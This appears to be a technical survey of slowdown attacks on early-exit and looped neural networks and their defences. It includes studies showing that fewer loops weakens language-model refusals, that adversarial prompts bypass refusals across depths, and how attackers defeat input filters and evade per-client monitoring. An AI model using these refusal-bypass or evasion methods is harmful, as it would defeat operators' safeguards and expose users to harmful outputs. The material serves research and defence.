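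Haque and Yang also found evidence against the idea that exits protect each other. They used the network's own weights to alter images so that the last layer's answer changed. Of the images that succeeded, more than 77% also changed the first exit's answer. This is a far higher share than in the *NEO-KD* experiment, perhaps because Haque and Yang's networks had no adversarial training.

### Refusals in looped language models

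Developers often train language models to refuse harmful requests. If they do this at one depth, the model may behave differently when an operator later runs fewer loops to save money. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect in Ouro and Huginn. In this study, the operator sets the depth, not an attacker.

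They used 260 harmful and 200 harmless requests from public test sets, and a separate model judged the answers. Since running fewer loops can produce broken text, they discarded very repetitive answers before scoring. These are the results for two Ouro models with extra training in reasoning:

| Loops | 1.4B: maths problems solved | 1.4B: helped with harmful requests | 2.6B: maths problems solved | 2.6B: helped with harmful requests |
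|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77.5% | 3.8% | 80.0% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 79.2% | 5.4% | 78.3% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 69.2% | 20.5% | 78.3% | 5.4% |
| 1 | 30.8% | 62.2% | 51.7% | 34.4% |

With two loops instead of four, the smaller model kept 89% of its maths accuracy, but its rate of helping with harmful requests rose about fivefold, from 0.038 to 0.205. An operator who checked only the maths score could easily accept the two-loop setting.

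The factor is large partly because the original rate was so low. Azizi and colleagues also measured the refusal gap, which is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones. By this measure, the smaller model kept 78% of its refusal behaviour at two loops, not far below the 89% of its maths ability that it kept. The larger model barely changed at two loops. At one loop, refusal fell faster than maths ability in all three models for which both were measured, but the difference was statistically clear in only one of them.

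An ordinary language model showed the opposite order, losing maths accuracy faster than its refusal gap. When Azizi and colleagues removed two of the 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B, the model kept 63% of its maths accuracy and 89% of its refusal gap.

The looped models still distinguished harmful requests internally. A simple classifier could separate harmful from harmless requests using the smaller reasoning model's internal data almost as well after one loop as after four. The later loops seem to turn this information into a refusal. In the larger model, which lost the least refusal behaviour, the internal pattern associated with refusing was already close to its final form after one loop.

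Ouro's exit gate does not compensate by running noticeably more loops on harmful requests. At the setting that stopped earliest, the smaller reasoning model averaged 2.44 loops on harmful requests and 2.40 on harmless ones, and the difference did not exceed 0.058 of a loop in any model or setting. This is unsurprising, because the gate was trained on improvements in next-token prediction. Azizi and colleagues tested an idealised rule that used correct labels to give harmful and harmless requests different numbers of loops. It did little better than a fixed depth because some harmful requests needed more loops than others.

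### When more loops are riskier

A second study from October 2026 found that the safest depth also depends on the kind of request. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*, tested Ouro with plain harmful requests and with adversarial prompts, which an automated search had written to get past refusals. They searched for prompts against each depth and tried all of them at every depth. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded on Ouro-1.4B, and how often two versions refused harmless requests:

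| Loops | Released model, plain requests | Released model, adversarial | After preference training, adversarial | After preference training, harmless requests refused | SafeBridge, adversarial | SafeBridge, harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.9% | 29.9% | 19.2% | 3.6% | 12.1% | 5.6% |
| 2 | 39.3% | 48.9% | 2.7% | 63.2% | 1.0% | 51.6% |
| 3 | 26.9% | 61.8% | 26.9% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 20.8% |
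| 4 | 24.4% | 61.1% | 35.4% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 6.0% |

On the released model, adversarial prompts worked about twice as often at four loops as at one. Ordinary preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, made the model much safer overall but left large differences between depths. Testing it only at two loops would have shown 2.7% of adversarial prompts succeeding, when 35.4% succeeded at four. At two loops, the model also refused 63% of harmless requests.

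Prompts written to attack the model at one depth often worked at other depths too. Depending on the search method, they succeeded on the released 1.4B model 50–74% of the time at the depth they were written for and 42–55% at other depths. An operator therefore can't rely on keeping the number of loops secret.

Both studies found that safety varies with depth, but they disagree on the size and direction of the effect. Azizi and colleagues found that Ouro-1.4B at full depth helped with 8% of plain requests, while Wang and colleagues found that it helped with 24%. They used different requests and judges. Only Azizi and colleagues filtered out broken text, which a judge may count as harmless because it is useless. Broken text could therefore explain part of the low success rate that Wang and colleagues found for adversarial prompts at one loop. Azizi and colleagues also tried standard adversarial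 prompts on the larger reasoning model, and the strongest set of prompts worked more often at one loop (83%) than at four (72%).

### Training the model at several depths

Azizi and colleagues trained Ouro-1.4B on examples of refusal in two ways. The standard method scored only the answer from the last loop, while the other chose a loop at random for each example. These are the results when the model ran one loop:

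| Training | Helped with harmful requests | Refused harmless requests | Refusal gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 27.0% | 40.0% | 0.26 |
| Last loop only | 0.9% | 86.5% | 0.12 |
| Random loop | 0.8% | 58.5% | 0.40 |

With both methods, the model almost never helped with harmful requests. Training at random depths led it to refuse fewer harmless requests than the other method did, in all three training runs. Maths accuracy at full depth stayed at 78.3%. The repair was still incomplete. A model that refuses more than half of harmless requests is of little use, and at two loops the model trained at random depths refused 28% of them, compared with 15% before training.

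Training at random depths helped more directly on Huginn. After standard training, Huginn complied with 3.1% of harmful requests when it ran 32 loops but 19.4% when it ran four. Training at random depths kept the rate at or below 4% for every depth from one loop to 32.

Training a model at several depths does not always make it safer. Wang and colleagues averaged the preference loss over all four loops, and adversarial prompts succeeded 21.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% when they applied the loss only to the last loop. The training data may explain why this failed while training at random depths worked for Azizi and colleagues. In 44% of the preference pairs, both answers were unsafe, so the model could learn to favour one unsafe answer over another.

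Their own method, SafeBridge, also uses labels that mark each answer as safe or unsafe. It gives loops 2, 3 and 4 a few trainable parameters of their own and passes information from the second loop directly to later ones. The training loss puts extra weight on the least safe depth and penalises answers whose safety score falls from one loop to the next. SafeBridge cut the overall success rate of adversarial prompts to 4.6% on the 1.4B model and from 44.9% to 9.9% on the 2.6B model. The labels mattered most, as removing the part of the loss that uses them raised the success rate on one test set from 4.4% to 20.8%.

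These figures probably overstate the protection against a determined attacker, because Wang and colleagues reused the same adversarial prompts for every version of a model instead of searching for new ones against SafeBridge. SafeBridge also didn't train the first loop directly, and 15% of plain harmful requests still succeeded there.

### Can an input force a shallow exit?

Neither study of looped models tested whether a prompt can make the exit gate stop early. Some attacks on accuracy shorten a classifier's computation, but only as a side effect of making an early exit give a wrong answer with high confidence.

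Haque and Yang's related attack on image networks makes every early exit wrong but leaves the last layer's answer unchanged. It succeeded on 86–97% of CIFAR-100 images and 11–81% of CIFAR-10 images, depending on the network. Running the full network on these images would not reveal the errors. However, the attack doesn't make the early exits confident, so the network might not stop at them.

Azizi and colleagues confirmed that stopping at a given loop runs the same computation whether the gate or the operator chooses it. If a prompt could make Ouro's gate stop early, the results for fewer loops should therefore apply. The attack would have to affect the answer's tokens as well as the prompt's. The gate also rarely stops after one loop, the setting that reduced refusals the most.

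Wang and colleagues found that, after preference training, adversarial prompts worked on Ouro-1.4B far more often at four loops than at two. A slowdown attack that forces extra loops could therefore in principle make the model less safe as well as slower. Every test fixed the number of loops, so the results don't show whether one prompt could do both.

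## Which defences work against slowdown, and what do they cost?

Training a network on inputs altered to slow it down, or filtering inputs before they reach it, weakens known attacks but does not limit the extra work a better attack could cause. A cap on the work each client or input can cause holds however the attacker alters the input, but it also applies to honest users whose inputs need the extra work.

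### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the usual protection against attacks on accuracy, and Hong and colleagues tested whether it also protects early exits. They trained a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 images altered to cause errors, then added exits and trained them on several kinds of altered images. In the table, "saving" means efficacy, the average share of computation that the exits save.

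| Altered images used to train the exits | Saving, ordinary images | Saving under DeepSloth | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy when an attack aims to cause errors at all exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (undefended network) | 77% | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| Standard attack on accuracy | 61% | 33% | 72% | 23% |
| Attack on the average of all exits | 53% | 32% | 72% | 35% |
| DeepSloth only | 74% | 44% | 72% | 14% |
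| DeepSloth and the standard attack | 61% | 33% | 73% | 23% |

Training the exits on attacks against accuracy let the network again save about a third of its computation under DeepSloth. The amplification factor fell from 4.3 to between 1.4 and 1.7, but this was partly because ordinary images now used more computation. Training on DeepSloth images alone saved the most computation but protected less well against attacks on accuracy. When Hong and colleagues trained on both kinds of attack image, the extra saving disappeared.

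The larger drawback is that accuracy on ordinary images fell by 16 or 17 percentage points in every version. All the versions started from the same adversarially trained base network, which probably explains most of the drop. Hong and colleagues did not report results for adversarially training only the exits.

Even if accuracy didn't matter, the training would save computation only when attacks are frequent. If a fraction $p$ of inputs are attacks, the undefended network uses $0.23 + 0.76p$ of the full computation on average, and the one trained on DeepSloth images uses $0.26 + 0.30p$. The trained network uses less once $p$ exceeds about 6.5%. For the network trained on the standard attack, the threshold is 33%.

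Adversarial training worked less well on text. Coalson and colleagues tried it on PABEE, a text model that exits when enough classifiers in a row agree, by attacking 20% of the texts in each training batch. With a patience of 6, the trained models saved only 4% of the computation on ordinary text. Their attack, WAFFLE, couldn't slow these models further because the models were already saving so little computation. WAFFLE still cut accuracy on film reviews from 92% to between 59% and 61%.

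Setting the patience to 2 lets a model exit as early as layer 3, but this helped little. With this setting, models trained on an ordinary attack saved 8% on film reviews and 13% on a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another. After training on WAFFLE's texts, the model for the second task saved 65% but chose the right one of two answers only 53% of the time.

### Cleaning the input

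Defenders can try to filter out the perturbation before the network processes the input, which requires no change to the network. *DefQ* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presented a filter that resembles JPEG compression. It divides the image into 8 × 8 pixel squares and converts each colour channel of a square into 64 numbers, which measure patterns from smooth shading to fine detail. It then rounds each number to a multiple of a step size between 20 and 60. With a step of 40, values of 85 and 95 both become 80, so a perturbation that moved the value from 85 to 95 disappears.

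The step varies by pattern. Qiu and colleagues set the steps by comparing ordinary images with their DeepSloth versions. The attack had changed patterns of medium fineness the most and smooth shading the least.

On VGG-16, the DefQ filter raised the saving under the DeepSloth attack from 2% to 53% and accuracy from 13% to 72%. It raised the saving from almost nothing to 44% on ResNet-56 and 55% on MobileNet. On ordinary images, the filter lowered the saving by only one or two percentage points and accuracy by two or three. Many cameras already compress images in a similar way, so the filter should add little computation.

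DefQ recovered less at the first few exits, which matter most when a small device runs the start of the network and a server runs the rest. A device holding the first three exits of VGG-16 could classify 55% of ordinary images by itself. The attack reduced that share to zero, and DefQ raised it to only 26%.

Correcting the writing is the equivalent of a filter for text. Coalson and colleagues asked ChatGPT to fix 50 attacked texts from each of two tasks. On the first task, a 12-layer model then exited at layer 7.5 on average instead of 11.5, and its accuracy rose from 54% to 66%. On the second, the average exit fell from layer 9.6 to 7.1, and accuracy rose from 56% to 80%. Grammarly, a grammar checker, made almost no difference to either, perhaps because WAFFLE's changes do more than break grammatical rules.

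Rewriting inputs makes little sense as a way to save time, because Coalson and colleagues found that their countermeasures took longer than the undefended model takes to answer. They suggest that an operator could run a rewriting model in-house, such as Vicuna-13B, but this has about a hundred times as many parameters as the classifier it would protect. Rewriting could be worthwhile if the operator already cleans its inputs for another reason. Coalson and colleagues did not test attacks designed to survive rewriting.

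### Attackers who know about the filter

The attacker in the DefQ tests did not account for the filter. The filter rounds its input, and rounding has no useful gradient, so a gradient-based attack can't compute gradients directly through it. Qiu and colleagues believed that defences of this kind could also defeat attackers who worked around the missing gradient, but they left testing this to future work.

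An attacker can get around the filter by applying it when computing the network's answer, then treating it as if it left the image unchanged when computing the gradient. This is the same approximation as the straight-through estimator used to train SkipNet's gates. The attack can succeed because rounding removes a small change only if the change doesn't cross a rounding boundary. With a step of 40, moving a value from 95 to 105 changes the rounded value from 80 to 120. If the filter is random, the attacker can average the gradient over several random versions.

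In *GateDrain*, Gu and colleagues tested filters against an attack that makes a small classifier send images to a larger one in the cloud. They tried twelve settings of six filters: JPEG compression, fewer colour levels, random noise, a median filter, random resizing, and a combination of fewer colour levels with the median filter. Without a filter, the attack sent 99.9% of images to the cloud. Strong JPEG compression worked best, lowering that share to 85.6% when attackers ignored the filter. The share was at least 99.8% with every setting when attackers took the filter into account.

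At their strongest settings, the filters also lowered the small classifier's accuracy on ordinary images by up to 6.1 percentage points and raised the share of those images sent to the cloud by up to 7.5 points. Blurring or compressing an image makes the classifier less confident, so a filter can cause some of the extra work it is meant to prevent.

Gu and colleagues did not test DefQ. Of the filters they tried, JPEG compression is the most similar to it, using the same conversion but different step sizes. DefQ also protected networks with 14 or 27 exits, where an attacker has to defeat every exit instead of one gate.

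The filter tests in *GateDrain* let attackers change each pixel value by up to eight levels, though without a filter, half a level was enough to send nearly every image to the cloud. A filter might do better if attackers were limited to much smaller changes. DefQ has not been tested against an attacker who takes it into account, so its good results apply only to attackers who don't know it is there.

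### Flagging clients whose inputs rarely exit early

An operator can also flag users whose inputs miss the early exits more often than the data used to set the thresholds did. Hong and colleagues suggest this defence but did not test it.

Such a monitor could detect an attack sooner if ordinary inputs rarely miss the exits. In their network split between a device and a server, 5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images missed the first exit. If a client's images are independent of one another, the chance that three in a row miss it is about 1 in 8,000, so three straight misses would be suspicious. On Tiny ImageNet, 67% of ordinary images missed it, so an ordinary client would have about a 2% chance of ten misses in a row. Monitoring therefore works best where the exits save the most computation, which is also where an attack can add the most.

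Real inputs are not independent, however, and some honest clients send mostly difficult ones. Kaplan's language model, for example, could rarely exit early on Chinese text, so a monitor calibrated on arithmetic problems would flag nearly everyone who wrote in Chinese.

An attacker can also stay below the threshold by mixing attack images with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, if a client sent one DeepSloth image for every nine ordinary ones, about 14% of its images would miss the first exit instead of 5%. This limits the damage one client can do, but an attacker can compensate by using many accounts.

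### Limits on each client

Bounded Escalation, the defence that Gu and colleagues propose in *GateDrain*, makes no attempt to identify attackers. It limits how many images clients can send to the cloud, whether or not anyone has altered them. When it refuses an image, the client receives the small classifier's answer, which the device has already computed. The design has four parts:

- Each client has an allowance of up to five images, which refills at 0.69 images per second, or 1.5 times the rate an ordinary client needs.
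- The server has room for 64 images and accepts one from an anonymous client only when it holds fewer than 32.
- Images from authenticated clients go ahead of anonymous ones, although the server finishes any image it has started.
- An optional shared allowance limits all anonymous clients together to 14.95 images per second, with an initial burst of up to 20.

In $W$ seconds, one client can send at most $5 + 0.69W$ images to the cloud. An attacker with $n$ accounts can send $n$ times as many, so a limit on each account doesn't limit the total. The shared allowance caps the total from all anonymous clients at $20 + 14.95W$ images, however many accounts the attacker opens.

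Gu and colleagues simulated 12 authenticated clients, 13 honest anonymous clients and an attacker with 250 accounts, who sent 25 images per second to the cloud in total. The delays in the table are 99th percentiles and leave out refused images:

| Defence | Delay for authenticated clients | Delay for all honest clients | Honest anonymous images refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,738 ms | 1,738 ms | 0.8% |
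| Allowance per client only | 1,730 ms | 1,729 ms | 1.8% |
| Priority only | 77 ms | 5,262 ms | 0.8% |
| First three parts | 77 ms | 1,600 ms | 2.8% |
| All four parts | 72 ms | 85 ms | 52.1% |

Priority alone protected authenticated clients almost completely, but it moved the whole delay to the anonymous ones. Only the shared allowance shortened the wait for both groups, by refusing half of the images that honest anonymous clients sent.

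The 13 honest anonymous clients together sent about 6 images per second to the cloud and the attacker sent 25, for a total of 31. The limit of 14.95 images per second lets through 48% of these. Since it applies equally to both kinds of traffic, it refuses about 52% of each. If the attacker sent 50 images per second, it would refuse about 73%. The attacker can therefore still deny anonymous users the better classifier, but those users will get an answer. Gu and colleagues estimate that average accuracy for all honest clients would fall from 89.7% to 85.5%.

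A simpler design provides much of this protection. A shared allowance with none of the other parts gave authenticated clients a delay of 97 milliseconds and refused about the same share of honest anonymous images as the full design. The other parts mattered when the operator wanted to refuse fewer images. With the shared allowance raised to 32 images per second, the full design refused about 3% of honest anonymous images and kept the authenticated delay at 76 milliseconds, compared with 1,623 milliseconds for the shared allowance alone. At this higher allowance, anonymous clients had fewer images refused but waited up to about 1.8 seconds in the full design's queue.

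Changing the perturbation can't defeat these limits, because the defence never examines the image. Gu and colleagues also tested attackers who used up to 2,500 accounts, sent requests at rates close to each account's allowance, or sent them in bursts. The delay for authenticated clients stayed below 90 milliseconds in every test. But the guarantee depends on keeping attackers out of the authenticated group, and the tests did not cover stolen credentials.

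Bounded Escalation also slightly worsens service when nobody is attacking. In ordinary traffic, it refused 1.25% of authenticated images, and the 99th-percentile delay across all clients rose from 166 to 217 milliseconds because anonymous clients waited longer.

The same kind of accounting could work inside one multi-exit network. An operator could give each client an allowance of deep-layer computation and return an earlier exit's answer once it runs out. This would suit a service whose users log in, but not one with mostly anonymous visitors.

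### A cap on the work for one input

A cap on blocks or steps limits the work that any single input can cause. In the network of ten equal blocks, where five inputs in six run four blocks and the sixth runs all ten, a cap of ten changes nothing because the network has only ten blocks. An attack can still raise an easy input from four blocks to ten, an amplification of 2.5.

A cap of seven lowers this to 1.75. It also lowers the average on ordinary inputs from 5 blocks to 4.5, but only because the hardest sixth of inputs now stop early. If accuracy on those inputs fell from 80% to 60%, overall accuracy would fall by 3.3 percentage points. With a cap of four, the attacker couldn't add any blocks, but every input in the example would run exactly four.

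How much a cap reduces accuracy depends on where the operator sets it. For the larger Ouro reasoning model, a limit of three loops hardly changed the test scores, while a limit of two lowered them sharply. A lower cap can also weaken a looped model's refusals of harmful requests, so the operator needs to repeat safety tests at the capped depth.

A network must also be able to produce a prediction when it reaches its cap. A multi-exit network can return the prediction from the last exit it reached. SkipNet has only one classifier, at the end, so a cap would have to close all the remaining gates once the budget ran out. SkipNet usually keeps the last few blocks of each group. An attacker might open early gates to use up the budget and force later blocks shut, turning a slowdown attack into an attack on accuracy. The operator could reserve part of the budget for the later blocks, but this would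 tighten the limit on the early ones.

The position of a cap matters as well as its size. Gu and colleagues' survey distinguishes caps on the work that enters a computationally heavy stage from caps on the results that leave it. An object detector, for example, proposes many boxes that might contain objects, then compares them with one another to remove duplicates. Comparing every pair among 10,000 boxes takes about 50 million comparisons. The detector may still make all of them if the cap only limits its output to 100 boxes. Letting only the 1,000 highest-scoring boxes into the comparison stage reduces the total to at most about 500,000.

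A limit on blocks, loops or retained tokens in a gated network has to take effect before the next block runs. A timeout that discards a late answer spares the user a longer wait, but it saves no computation unless it also stops the network. Limits on incoming work can also affect legitimate inputs, since a crowded street may contain more objects than the detector is allowed to process. Gu and colleagues warn that such caps can reduce usefulness and treat some users unfairly.

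### Fixed budgets

A fixed budget gives every input the same amount of computation, so an attacker cannot increase it. Static networks, looped models with a fixed number of loops, and Mixture-of-Depths all work this way.

A static network runs the same blocks for every input, so hard inputs get no more computation than easy ones. In the BlockDrop experiments, running the same blocks for every image lowered accuracy only a little on CIFAR-10 but more on CIFAR-100. For an easy task, a static network of the right size therefore defends against slowdown with little loss of accuracy.

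A static network also avoids the differences in running time that an operator would otherwise have to hide by padding every answer to the longest time. *Weaponizing the Exit* tested two partial ways of hiding them: ignoring some exits at random and adding random amounts of dummy computation. Both made its attack less accurate but also reduced the speedup.
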